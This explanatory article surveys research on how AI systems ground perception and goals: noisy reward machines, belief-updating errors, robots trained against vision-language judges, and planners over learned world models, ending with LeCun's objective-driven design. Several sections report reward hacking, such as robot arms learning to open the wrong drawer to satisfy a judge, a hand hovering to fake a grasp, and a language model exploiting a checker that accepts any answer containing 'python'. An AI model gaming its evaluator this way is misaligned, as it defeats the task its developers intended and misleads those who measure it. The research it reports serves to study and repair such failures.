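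Uncertainty-aware systems are designed to reveal shortcuts, on the assumption that some will remain. One method, called bears, trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for learning different concepts. If the rules allow only one way to recognise a green light, all the networks have to learn it, but one may label pedestrians as red lights while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Where the networks disagree, the system reports low confidence. People can then focus their labelling on those concepts, which takes fewer labels than choosing pictures by a single network's confidence.

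A single network often can't express this kind of uncertainty. Suppose it can determine that a picture shows either a pedestrian or a red light, but not which. If it gives each a probability of 0.5 and treats them as independent, it also gives "neither" a probability of 0.25, and the car has a one-in-four chance of going. A newer method, NeSyDM, avoids this by filling in the concepts in steps, so that once it has ruled out a red light, it can give the pedestrian a probability of 1. It needs only one network and, according to the overview, its confidence reflects its errors at least as well as that of bears.

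Other work changes how the network and the rules connect. Takemura and Inoue tie each network output to one specific logical statement, which reduced shortcuts in their digit experiments. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) aims to build existing domain knowledge into the training objective.

Learning the rules as well would make the problem worse. The network could then learn wrong concepts and wrong rules whose errors cancel out, and the overview reports that these joint shortcuts can vastly outnumber the ordinary kind. Even good concept labels wouldn't guarantee correct rules. Writing the rules by hand therefore removes a source of error, though it doesn't fix the concepts.

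### What labelling leaves unsolved

Reasoning shortcuts arise when perception is trained through the task, so they are not an argument against a system like the weeding robot, whose detector was never trained through the spraying task. When people label the concepts directly and cover every relevant combination, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights gets a worse training score, which removes the ambiguity.

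Ordinary misperception remains a problem. On BDD-OIA, the network that learned only from concept labels scored just 60 out of 100 on concepts. It failed to recognise many of the things people had labelled, much as TaxiNet misread the taxiway in the dark. A shortcut through the rules can't explain this, because the network never trained on the actions.

Labels can also teach the wrong concept. In many BDD-OIA pictures where a left turn was correct, the labellers had marked as absent the concepts that would justify the turn. Every version of the system that Marconato and colleagues built on the written rules also reported them as absent. Using large pretrained models to label pictures would save money, but the overview warns that they can misread even basic concepts, and a network trained on their labels would learn those mistakes.

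## A mining robot that cannot tell gold from pyrite

Even a detector trained on good labels is sometimes wrong. In a task with several steps, a machine that misreads one step can carry the mistake through the rest. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, using simulated robots. In the simplest case, a robot has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot.

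The robot moves around a small grid. Four cells on the far side contain gold, and two cells nearer the depot contain iron pyrite, which is worthless. The robot can't tell the two apart. It has only an estimated probability that each cell contains gold. The estimate is 0.6 for one of the pyrite cells and 0.3 for the other.

### A task written as a small machine

The robot needs a memory, because reaching the depot is worth something only after it has found gold. People supply this memory as a *reward machine*, a short list of states with rules for moving between them:

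- In the state "no gold yet", digging up gold leads to the state "carrying gold".
- In the state "carrying gold", reaching the depot ends the task with a reward of 1.
- In the state "no gold yet", reaching the depot ends the task with nothing.

The rules use two concepts, "gold" and "depot". A *labelling function* determines which concepts hold at each step. Most earlier research assumed that this function was perfect, which is easy to arrange in a simulator. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that on a real road, slush on the lens or a truck in front can hide the colour of a traffic light. The 2024 experiments therefore give the robot a detector that can be wrong.

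Reinforcement learning still trains the agent to choose actions, as it did in Pong and CoinRun, but here the finished agent keeps using the written task description. Its network receives the robot's observations and an estimate of the reward machine's current state. If that estimate is wrong, the robot may skilfully carry out the wrong step.

### From reports to a belief

Li and colleagues compare three ways of producing this estimate.

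*Naive tracking* treats each report as fact. If the detector gives gold a probability of at least 0.5, the machine moves to "carrying gold". One dig at the 0.6 cell triggers this move, and later reports cannot undo the mistake because no rule leads back from that state.

*Independent updating* keeps a probability for each state of the machine, called a belief. If b is the current probability that the robot has gold and p is the detector's probability for the latest dig, then

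new b = b + (1 − b) × p

At the 0.3 cell, the first dig raises b from 0 to 0.3. The second raises it to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.51, and after k digs it is

1 − 0.7^k

which is 0.97 after ten digs. This would be correct for ten different cells with unrelated contents. But a single cell either has gold or doesn't, so the second dig can't succeed where the first failed. Given what the robot knows, the correct probability stays at 0.3 however often it digs.

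*Temporal dependency modelling* estimates the state of the machine from the whole history, so it can account for reports that are right or wrong together. In the mining task, a simple rule does this by updating the belief only the first time the robot digs in a cell. This requires recognising a cell where the robot has already dug, which is hard with camera images that never repeat exactly, so the researchers trained a neural network to estimate the state in the more complex environments.

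Li and colleagues prove that, assuming the best possible detector, only temporal dependency modelling can always give the correct belief when part of the world is hidden. A variation on the mining task shows why. If a robot digs at a cell with a 0.5 chance of gold and a laboratory then reports that the ore was pyrite, the correct probability that it has gold drops to zero. Independent updating can't lower this probability below 0.5 because its formula can only add to it.

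### Digging, reversing and waiting

In the mining task, the robot with naive tracking usually dug at the nearby 0.6 cell and took its pyrite straight to the depot. With independent updating, it dug repeatedly in the same places before leaving. With temporal dependency modelling, it dug in several different cells, which actually improves the odds of getting gold.

In a second environment, a simulated car has to collect a package from beyond a traffic light and bring it home. It has only a forward-facing camera, so it can't see the light when it enters the junction in reverse. Running a red light incurs a penalty once the car gets home. With naive tracking, the car often reversed through the junction, including on red. The light was red less than half the time, so naive tracking recorded no violation. Independent updating kept some probability of a violation, and the car learned to face the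 light and wait for green, as it did with temporal dependency modelling.

The third environment reverses the ranking of the two simpler methods. A cleaning robot starts in the foyer of a house and earns a reward for leaving once the kitchen is clean. Each of three chores has a one-in-three chance of being done already, but the robot can't check from the foyer. Independent updating treats each time step in the foyer as a new one-in-three chance that a chore is done, so the belief that a particular chore is done rises to 1 − (2/3)^t after t steps. The belief that all three are done is the cube of this.

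| Steps in the foyer | One chore done | All three done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 4% |
| 2 | 56% | 17% |
| 5 | 87% | 65% |
| 10 | 98% | 95% |
| Correct belief at any time | 33% | 4% |

The robot wandered around outside the kitchen and never did the chores. With naive tracking, it went in and cleaned, but for a poor reason. Naive tracking recorded every chore as undone because one in three is less than half, and this sent the robot to where it could see whether they were done.

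Temporal dependency modelling worked in all three environments and in a fourth, where a robot car has to touch a pillar of a named colour. Agents that used it learned about as quickly as an "oracle" agent with perfect labels and ended up performing about as well. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of the four. The written task description therefore helped a lot, even with an unreliable detector.

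All three methods produced good behaviour in the pillar task, although naive tracking and independent updating gave poor estimates on recordings of random driving. The detector was least certain when the car was almost close enough to count as touching a pillar, and the trained cars could avoid this uncertainty by driving closer. A machine that acts in closed loop can avoid situations where its detector makes errors, as well as seek them out, if avoiding them earns a real reward.

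### The rewards were correct

None of these failures came from a corrupted reward. During training, the simulator calculated rewards from what actually happened, so a robot that delivered pyrite got no reward. The detector's mistakes affected only the belief that the policy received as input.

In theory, a bad belief should do no harm, because the policy also receives the robot's history, and Li and colleagues prove that the choice of detector doesn't change the best possible behaviour. The mining robot's input included a record of the cells where it had already dug. But training doesn't always find the best policy. A high belief in having gold probably went with real rewards often enough for the robot to learn to rely on it, and digging again was an easy way to raise that belief.

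The robot in the foyer failed because of its belief and not its goal, since agents with perfect labels did the chores under the same written task. A bystander could still mistake the failure for a wish to avoid housework. It wasn't strictly a misperception either, because "one in three" is the best estimate that any detector could give from the foyer. The error came from the hand-written formula that combined these estimates over time, so even the best detector would not have fixed it.

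Strictly speaking, training also didn't exploit these errors, because a false belief earned no extra reward. That protection disappears if the reward comes from the detector's own reports. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) use such a reward in a later system, described in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, and acknowledge the risk of reward hacking.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Robots with real cameras face the same problem. *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection* (2014) explains that if neither the robot nor the scene moves, successive images differ only by sensor noise, so the detector's outputs are strongly correlated. It proposes treating views as more independent the further apart they are taken. An uncertain robot should therefore move around an object instead of taking more images from the same position. The starfish robot would likewise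 gain less than it might seem from photographing one spiky coral several times from the same spot.

A robot with many connected estimates can also count evidence twice at a single moment, because information from one sensor can reach the same estimate by two routes. *Behavior Generation for the Real World* (2026), a tutorial on one such design, notes that this double counting makes the robot overconfident and affects its behaviour as well as its perception. More conservative ways of combining estimates avoid the problem but discard some real information.

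Another option is to track several possible states. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested this with a hidden event that caused several perception errors at once. A method that committed to a single state failed badly, while one that kept a set of plausible states enlarged the set in response. That is safer, though a larger set gives a planner less precise information.

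### Learning the task from unreliable sensors

Other researchers have tried to learn the reward machine itself. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which infers the steps of a task from attempts recorded by unreliable sensors. Its agents performed about as well as agents with handcrafted machines in most tests. The paper also found that accepting sensor reports only above a fixed probability can fail if the threshold is set badly. When a detected event had a 0.8 probability of being real, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but with a threshold of 0.9 the agent rejected every report and learned nothing.

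A longer study, Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, includes an office robot that has to fetch coffee. Two of the 108 cells in the office have a coffee machine, and the robot's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time. When the sensor responds, the probability that there really is a coffee machine is

(0.99 × 2) / (0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 106) = 0.65

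As with rare starfish, many detections are false, here about a third, even though the sensor is accurate. Prob-IRM treats each reading as independent, so if the robot stays in place and the sensor keeps responding, the belief rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then to 0.96. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this flaw but report that it had little practical effect in their experiments.

One of their tests suggests that accumulating belief can still cause trouble. When all the relevant sensors were unreliable, agents with the correct handcrafted machine did worse than agents with a learned one. The handcrafted machine gained a little false belief at each step that the coffee had already been fetched and delivered, which could end an attempt early. The learned machine accumulated that belief more slowly. So a rule that is correct for perfect perception may not be the best rule for a real detector.

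But learning the reward machine gives up the main advantage of writing it by hand, because training then determines the task. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the robot can enter only after visiting the coffee machine. Every successful attempt would then fit both "fetch coffee, then go to the office" and "go to the office", and Prob-IRM would learn the shorter version, without the coffee. As in CoinRun, the training data would fit both the intended goal and a simpler one.

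### A vision-language model as the detector

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, November 2026) combines reward machines with a general-purpose vision-language model, which identifies concepts in images without extra training. A language model can also write the reward machine from a plain English instruction. It wrote a correct one in 114 of 120 attempts, and the other six were malformed. Experts wrote the reward machines for the main experiments.

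Their system weighs each report by how often the model detects that concept correctly and how often it raises a false alarm. It also uses physical constraints, such as the fact that a drawer has to be unlocked before it can open, so a false report of an open drawer can't make the system mark the task complete too early. The table shows how often a simulated robot arm succeeded with each way of tracking progress.

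| Task | Naive | Independent | With error rates and constraints | Perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer and window | 59% | 49% | 98% | 98% |
| Close both and lock them | 16% | 13% | 53% | 97% |
| Put cube in drawer | 84% | 84% | 87% | 86% |
| Put cube in drawer, open window | 53% | 44% | 73% | 72% |

The new method matched perfect labels on three of the four tasks. The exception was the only task that required recognising a *closed* drawer and window, which the vision-language model did least reliably. Independent updating did no better than naive tracking on any of the four tasks.

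With this method, later reports can lower the belief. Suppose the belief that the arm has opened a drawer is 50%, an opened drawer stays open, and the detector is right 90% of the time whether the drawer is open or closed. A report of "closed" then lowers the belief to 10%.

But the formula still treats errors in successive images as independent. With the same detector, each report of "open" multiplies the odds by nine. If the odds start at 1 to 100, three reports raise them to 729 to 100, a belief of 88%. If glare on the drawer front caused all three reports, they provide only as much evidence as one, and the belief should be about 8%.

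### What the remedies require

| Remedy | What it needs | Where that may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal dependency modelling | 2,000 episodes labelled with the machine's true state, for each task | New tasks, or tasks with rare but important steps |
| Prob-IRM | Each sensor's accuracy, and certain knowledge of how each attempt ended | Places where nobody checks the result |
| Error rates and constraints | Correct labels for some recordings, and a description of what is physically possible | Surroundings that differ from the recordings |
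| Linking similar views | A model of how errors depend on viewpoint | Robots with a fixed camera, which can't get an independent view |

Li and colleagues' agents also needed true rewards during training, although they could act without them afterwards. A simulator supplies true rewards and labels automatically, but in a real kitchen a person would have to inspect the dishes to provide them.

Measured error rates can also stop applying when conditions change, as TaxiNet's did in the dark. A robot that relied on error rates measured in daylight could give its detector's outputs far too much weight at night.

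## Robots trained to satisfy a learned visual judge

The mining robot got no reward for mistaking pyrite for gold, because the simulator rewarded only real gold. Many robotics teams have no such measurement to base rewards on. They write the goal as a sentence, such as "open the middle drawer", and a vision-language model scores video of each attempt. Reinforcement learning then trains the robot to get high scores, so an attempt that the model wrongly scores as a success gets the same reward as a real success.

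The robot's way of choosing actions, its *policy*, is also learned, so this is not the two-part design. People write only the sentence and the instruction to maximise the score. But it is a hard test of grounding, because training reinforces whatever makes the judge report success. If training finds an error in the judge, the robot learns to exploit it.

### The wrong drawer

*CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) started with a simulated robot arm that had learned to open drawers from demonstrations. It opened the middle drawer in 17.2% of attempts. In another 14.1%, it instead pulled the upper drawer, which was already ajar, further open. Most of the remaining attempts achieved little.

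The team then trained this policy for 5,040 attempts on scores from Robometer, a judge that takes eight video frames and the instruction and returns a probability of success. For comparison, they trained the same starting policy on the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Training signal | Opens the middle drawer | Opens only the wrong drawer |
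|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B, another judge | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The 1.6 is well within the margin of error. All five Robometer runs raised both figures, so a team watching only the success rate would have thought the training was working.

The policies behaved the same way on a physical arm, a Franka Research 3, which ran 120 trials for each condition without further training. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 10.8% of trials and only the wrong drawer in 8.3%. After training on Robometer, the figures were 17.5% and 24.2%. After training on the true measurement, they were 20.0% and 10.0%. The wrong-drawer rate was therefore 14.2 points higher with Robometer than with the true measurement. The size of that gap is uncertain, but it is clearly above zero (the 95% interval runs from about 4 to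 25 points).

### Why the judge looked accurate

Engineers often test a judge with AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. A perfect judge gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer got 0.850 overall but only 0.539, close to chance, when the only failures included were wrong-drawer ones.

The good overall figure comes from the mix of failures. Of 424 failed attempts, 72 opened the wrong drawer and 352 did something else, usually very little. Robometer separated successes from those 352 with an AUROC of 0.914, and the total is a weighted average:

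(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

The judge passed its test on a mix with five easy failures for every hard one. Training then reduces the easy failures and increases the hard ones, so the robot's failures no longer match that mix.

Luo and colleagues also rescored stored videos with different instructions. With "pick up the cup", nearly every score fell to about 0.01. With "open the top drawer", videos in which the arm had opened the middle drawer still scored higher (0.75) than videos in which it had opened the top one (0.60). Robometer's scores depended on whether the instruction was about opening a drawer, but hardly on which drawer it named. People had specified the goal correctly by writing "middle", but that word had almost no effect on the reward.

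### Which outcomes grow

A short calculation explains why success and failure rose together. Suppose an attempt can end in several ways. Outcome c has probability p₀(c) before training and receives the score r(c). Training looks for new probabilities p(c) that maximise

Σ p(c)·r(c) − β·Σ p(c)·log[p(c)/p₀(c)]

The first sum is the expected score. The second is the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the policy has moved from where it started, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Many training methods include this penalty or a similar one to keep a policy from changing too abruptly.

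At the best p, moving a sliver of probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total. This means that r(c) − β·log[p(c)/p₀(c)] has the same value, k, for every outcome. Solving for p(c) gives

p(c) = p₀(c)·exp(r(c)/β) / Z

where Z = exp(k/β) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each outcome's starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales. When β is large, so that training changes the policy only a little, an outcome grows exactly when its score is above the average score of all attempts.

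The numbers in this example are made up, but they resemble the drawer task. The average score at the start is 0.285.

| Outcome | Score | Start | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right drawer | 0.65 | 20% | 36% | 68% | 94% |
| Wrong drawer | 0.60 | 15% | 25% | 31% | 6% |
| Neither | 0.10 | 65% | 39% | 1% | 0% |

The judge scores opening the right drawer at 0.65 and opening the wrong one at 0.60. When optimisation gets stronger, both outcomes at first become more common as fewer attempts open nothing. The share of attempts that open the wrong drawer doubles before it declines, because the small difference in scores only matters when optimisation is very strong.

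If the wrong drawer scores 0.70 instead, its share rises from 15% to 28%, 55% and 90% as optimisation gets stronger. The right drawer's share rises from 20% to 34% and 44%, then drops to 10%. A falling success rate is the usual sign of an exploited reward, but here success falls only under the strongest optimisation. Luo and colleagues saw such a drop in a more restricted experiment, where training could only choose among 24 fixed noise patterns that steer the policy. In one run, successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

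The rule is only approximate for a full policy, because attempts with the same outcome vary in score and training can produce new behaviour. When the researchers reweighted the starting policy's 512 attempts this way, success rose by 9.7 points and the wrong drawer by 7.2. Eight Robometer runs produced increases of 10.0 and 10.2 points, respectively.

### A prediction made in advance

Predicting a failure before training is a better test of the rule. Luo and colleagues did this with a task where the arm had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The starting policy chose a cube mostly by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually did so instead of stacking the target. The score to beat was therefore the score for stacking the target, not the average over all attempts.

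Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from one of the two positions. With a decoy cube of a slightly different red in that position, decoy stacks scored 0.67 on average and target stacks 0.55, so the researchers predicted that training on Robometer's scores would increase the rate of decoy stacks. It rose from 20% to 69%, while training on true success reduced it to zero. They predicted no increase with the cubes swapped, and the rate fell from 18% to zero. A third arrangement, with both a near-red and a blue decoy in training, gave the same result as the swap, again as predicted.

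In those last two arrangements, the arm ended up stacking the right cube in 84% and 88% of attempts. With the same judge and the same sentence, training produced a robot that competently stacked either the right cube or the wrong one, depending on where the cubes stood.

The check takes little effort. Engineers run the starting policy up to 512 times, label how each attempt ended, and compare the judge's average scores for each outcome. The prediction was correct in all nine of the team's studies, though two of the predictions were made after the training. Without a simulator, a person can label the videos by hand. But somebody has to think of "wrong object" as a category first, and the averages hide any failure that nobody has named.

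### Putting the other drawers back

Training more gently doesn't solve the problem, since wrong-drawer failures increased with every step away from the starting policy. The repair instead edits the video that the judge, Robometer, scores. After each attempt, the program renders the eight frames again with the robot and the middle drawer in their recorded positions and every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started. If the arm opened only the upper drawer, the edited video shows the arm moving in front of a cabinet whose drawers stay still.

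On the edited frames, wrong-drawer attempts averaged 0.19, below the overall average of 0.27, so the rule predicted no increase. Training raised success by 14.1 points and changed wrong-drawer failures by 1.9 points, about the same as training with the true measurement did. On the physical arm, wrong-drawer failures occurred in 10.8% of trials instead of 24.2%. In the stacking arrangement that had gone wrong, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%.

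Rendering the frames again without moving anything back didn't help. Withholding the reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than a millimetre didn't help either, because 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had also nudged another drawer. With this rule, successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs no labels of success or failure, but it does need a simulator that specifies which object is the middle drawer. Robometer lacked this link between the phrase and the object. People and the simulator supply it, so the judge only has to recognise that a drawer has opened.

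### Judges that report success too early

Exploiting a visual judge is an old problem. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand from people's judgements of short video clips. The hand was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona et al., 2026) describes a more complete failure. A robot had to fit a nut onto a peg, and a general-purpose vision-language model judged whether it had succeeded. The model often signaled success while the robot was still picking up the nut. Across five training runs, the reward from the model kept rising, but the robot never completed the task.

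To fix this, a second model proposes new wordings of the instruction, and the program tests each on clips from a few demonstrations, weighting false positives far more heavily than misses. On a can-moving task, the false-positive rate on these clips fell from 26.1% to zero, but the judge also recognised fewer real successes, 68.8% instead of 100%. Policies trained with the new wordings generally did better. When a physical robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate was about 20 percentage points higher than with the original wording and close to the rate with a hand-written success test.

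Some of the new instructions were false. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the judge classified it as red when the gripper was in a certain position. The false description worked better because it matched how the judge linked words to images. A person who reads the instruction to find out what the robot is trained to do may therefore be misled. Also, the clips come from expert demonstrations, so they contain few of the odd positions that a robot reaches while learning.

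Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SOLE-R1*, trained a judge specifically for this job. The judge writes out its reasoning about what has changed in the video, then estimates progress towards the goal. Robots began with random movements and learned from these estimates alone, without demonstrations. They reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the judge and 5 when Gemini models were. Those general-purpose models date from 2025, and newer ones may judge better.

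The researchers also compared how successful each policy appeared to its judge with how successful it really was. Under GPT-5 and Gemini, many policies scored high and achieved almost nothing. Under SOLE-R1, policies that failed mostly scored low too. A review of 100 attempts found different errors behind the failures:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% |
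| Could not tell an object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Relied on appearances that go with success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

The general-purpose models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one, or a nearby gripper for a grasp. These mistakes resemble the one the 2017 hand caused by exploiting the camera angle. SOLE-R1's training videos included attempts that the researchers had deliberately spoiled by inserting random movements. When they left these attempts out, policies exploited the judge much more often.

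SOLE-R1 typically fails by giving too little reward for partial progress, which leaves the robot unskilled. A false positive instead teaches the robot to do something other than the task. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* that false positives do more damage than misses. They found that agents in games often learned less from a vision-language judge than from a simple bonus for exploring. The judges compared a summary of the video with a summary of the instruction, which made "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" look nearly the same.

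### Random errors and reachable ones

Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude in *Checking the Checkers* that how often a judge errs matters less than whether a model can find those errors during training. They draw on 58 studies of language models trained on automatically checked answers. The studies cover mathematics, code and text rather than robots, but the reasoning carries over.

Suppose a checker wrongly accepts a share f of failures and wrongly rejects a share m of successes, both at random. A success then earns 1 − m on average and a failure earns f. The difference is

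J = 1 − f − m

As long as J is positive, training still favours success, but learning is slower, which can mean a worse result when the training budget is fixed. In one of the studies, a model whose rewards were reversed on 40% of the questions reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. However, another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

The drawer example shows what changes when the errors have a pattern. The starting shares are still 20%, 15% and 65%, and two judges each accept 90% of successes. Judge A also accepts a random 20% of failures, while Judge B accepts every wrong-drawer attempt and no other failure.

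| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures wrongly accepted | 20% | 19% |
| Average score, right drawer | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Average score, wrong drawer | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Average score, neither | 0.20 | 0 |
| Average score, all attempts | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Judge B makes slightly fewer errors than judge A. But judge A scores both kinds of failure below average, so they become less common with training, while judge B gives its highest scores to attempts at the wrong drawer, which become the robot's main behavior.

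The policy also has to produce the outcome that the judge scores wrongly. The rule multiplies starting probabilities, so it can't make an outcome that never occurs more likely, however highly the judge would score it. Gupta and Joshi report the same dependence. In a controlled experiment, a checker that accepted any answer containing the word "python" reduced a model's accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When a false positive worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it, because honest answers received higher rewards.

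### Fixed planners and learned forecasts

All these policies learned their judge's errors during training. The arm that learned to pull the upper drawer no longer uses Robometer, so correcting Robometer would not change the arm's behavior until someone retrained the arm. This is still not goal misgeneralization, which requires correct feedback during training, but the finished robot has the same kind of problem.

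A hand-written planner is closer to the two-part design. Several experiments from 2026 test one in simulation, with the goal given as a picture. A learned encoder turns images into lists of numbers, called *latent states*, and a learned world model predicts which latent state a sequence of actions will lead to. The hand-written objective is to minimize the distance between that prediction and the encoded goal picture. Without training a policy, the planner samples a few hundred random action sequences, keeps those with the smallest distances, samples new ones near them, and repeats.

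The planner exploits errors anyway. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) stopped the search after each round and carried out the best plan so far. In one task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall between two rooms. Its success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept dropping. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that some earlier plan had solved. In a typical failure, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

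This was a serious problem in seven of the 13 combinations of model, task and planner they tested. Those seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, while the other six lost 8% or less. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped in the wall task but not in one where a robot arm moves a cube. They also could not identify the bad plans from the world model's own output, because the predicted endings looked as realistic as those of good plans.

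Statisticians call the underlying effect the *optimizer's curse*. If many options are about equally good and each estimate contains an independent random error of typical size σ, the best-looking of N options looks better than it is by roughly

σ × √(2 ln N)

That is 3.4σ with 300 options and 4.3σ with the 9,000 that a planner of this kind may evaluate for one plan. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this reasoning to explain failures in Metaworld, a set of robot tasks. In one failure, the model predicted that an action would open a door, but the door stayed half open. Averaging 30 similar demonstrations and carrying out the result, with no model, solved 127 of 168 tasks, while letting the model choose among demonstrations solved at most 87.

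Exploitation doesn't explain every failed plan, however. Jia and colleagues looked at 20 failures in a task of pushing a T-shaped block. In 17 of them, the written cost rated a known solution better than everything they had recorded the planner trying, but the planner hadn't found that solution. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) likewise warns that a success rate measures the model and the planner together.

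The encoder recognised an open door well enough, but the planner was exploiting the world model's bad predictions. When Jia and colleagues applied the cost to pictures of what really happened in Metaworld, it separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.54 when they applied it to the model's predictions. Strictly speaking, this is evidence against trusting a learned world model, which a design that learned only to recognise the present wouldn't contain.

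Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found a fault closer to perception. In a two-room task, the distance between latent states stopped growing once the agent was about 80 units from the goal and shrank beyond about 120, so moving away from the goal could lower the planner's cost. The forecasts were reasonably good at the range the planner used. A planner could exploit this fault even with perfect forecasts, although the distances alone don't show how often it would.

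Because a planner runs its models again for each plan, engineers can repair it without retraining a policy. Tian and colleagues added a small network that infers, from the predicted states, the movement that should have produced them. The planner penalizes a plan if this movement doesn't match the planned one. In the wall task, the success rate after 30 rounds rose from 39% to 76%, and planning time increased by at most 3.1%. The added network is itself learned, so a planner might eventually find its errors too.

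New observations also help. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) reports a maze task in which the plan with the best score was no more likely to succeed than a random one from the end of the search. The agent still reached its goal in 91% of episodes, helped by a wide search and by replanning from each new image. Replanning can reveal that the agent is on the wrong side of a wall, but it can't undo an action that has already done harm.

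## LeCun's hard-wired goals over a learned world model

Yann LeCun's proposal, the best-known one for general AI with hand-specified goals, also centres on a planner that searches a learned world model for the plan with the lowest written cost. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, for work on neural networks. He was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, which had raised over $1 billion to develop world models when he gave the lecture reported in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

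LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, sketches the design and expects that making it work will probably take many years. Its main modules are:

| Module | What it does | Written or learned |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Estimates the current state of the world | Learned |
| World model | Fills in what the sensors miss and predicts the results of actions | Learned |
| Intrinsic cost | Scores how bad a state is | Written and never changed |
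| Critic | Predicts the intrinsic cost of later states | Learned |
| Actor | Searches for the cheapest sequence of actions | Written search, learned habits |
| Configurator | Prepares the other modules for each task | Learned, by a method LeCun leaves open |

The cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ·ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ·TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which for a robot might penalise a low battery, dangerous heat or signs that a person is in pain. The TC terms come from the critic, and the configurator sets the weights u and v. LeCun insists that neither learning nor outside modification may change the intrinsic cost, because the agent's behaviour could drift if they did.

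LeCun prefers an objective to a list of if-then rules because an objective is easier to design and lets the agent adapt to unforeseen conditions. The weeding robot's formula doesn't let it adapt in this way, which is also why the robot never seeks out glare.

### How the agent would choose a plan

The agent chooses an action in six steps, which engineers know as model-predictive control:

1. The perception module estimates the current state.
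2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, and the agent repeats the prediction and scoring.
6. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and starts again.

Suppose a household robot has to bring a hot pan to the table while a child stands in the way. Its intrinsic cost includes the chance of hurting someone, weighted 100, and the energy used, weighted 1. The critic adds a term for leaving the task unfinished, weighted 10.

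| Plan | Chance of harm | Task unfinished | Energy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | 0.20 | 0 | 2 | 22 |
| Around the child | 0.01 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The robot goes around the child, but it could go straight ahead without any change to the cost terms people wrote. If the world model wrongly predicted that the child would step aside, and so put the chance of harm at 0.01, going straight would have a cost of only 3. It would also have a cost of 3 if the configurator lowered the weight on harm from 100 to 5, while going around would have a cost slightly above 4.

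### Why LeCun expects it to be safe

In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", unlike language models, which developers make safe by fine-tuning. In his Harvard slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he describes the aim as systems that can plan and reason "yet are steerable and safe". Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his view that objectives and built-in guardrails would make such systems "safe by construction".

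Fine-tuning covers the common questions, but LeCun says in an interview, *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), that there is always a long tail of others. A planner scores each plan before acting, even in situations new to it. In his lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that producing actions without being able to predict their consequences "might be dangerous".

This is an advantage because a guardrail term applies to every plan the agent considers. But the term scores predicted states, so it can only ensure that the agent picks plans the world model predicts will be safe.

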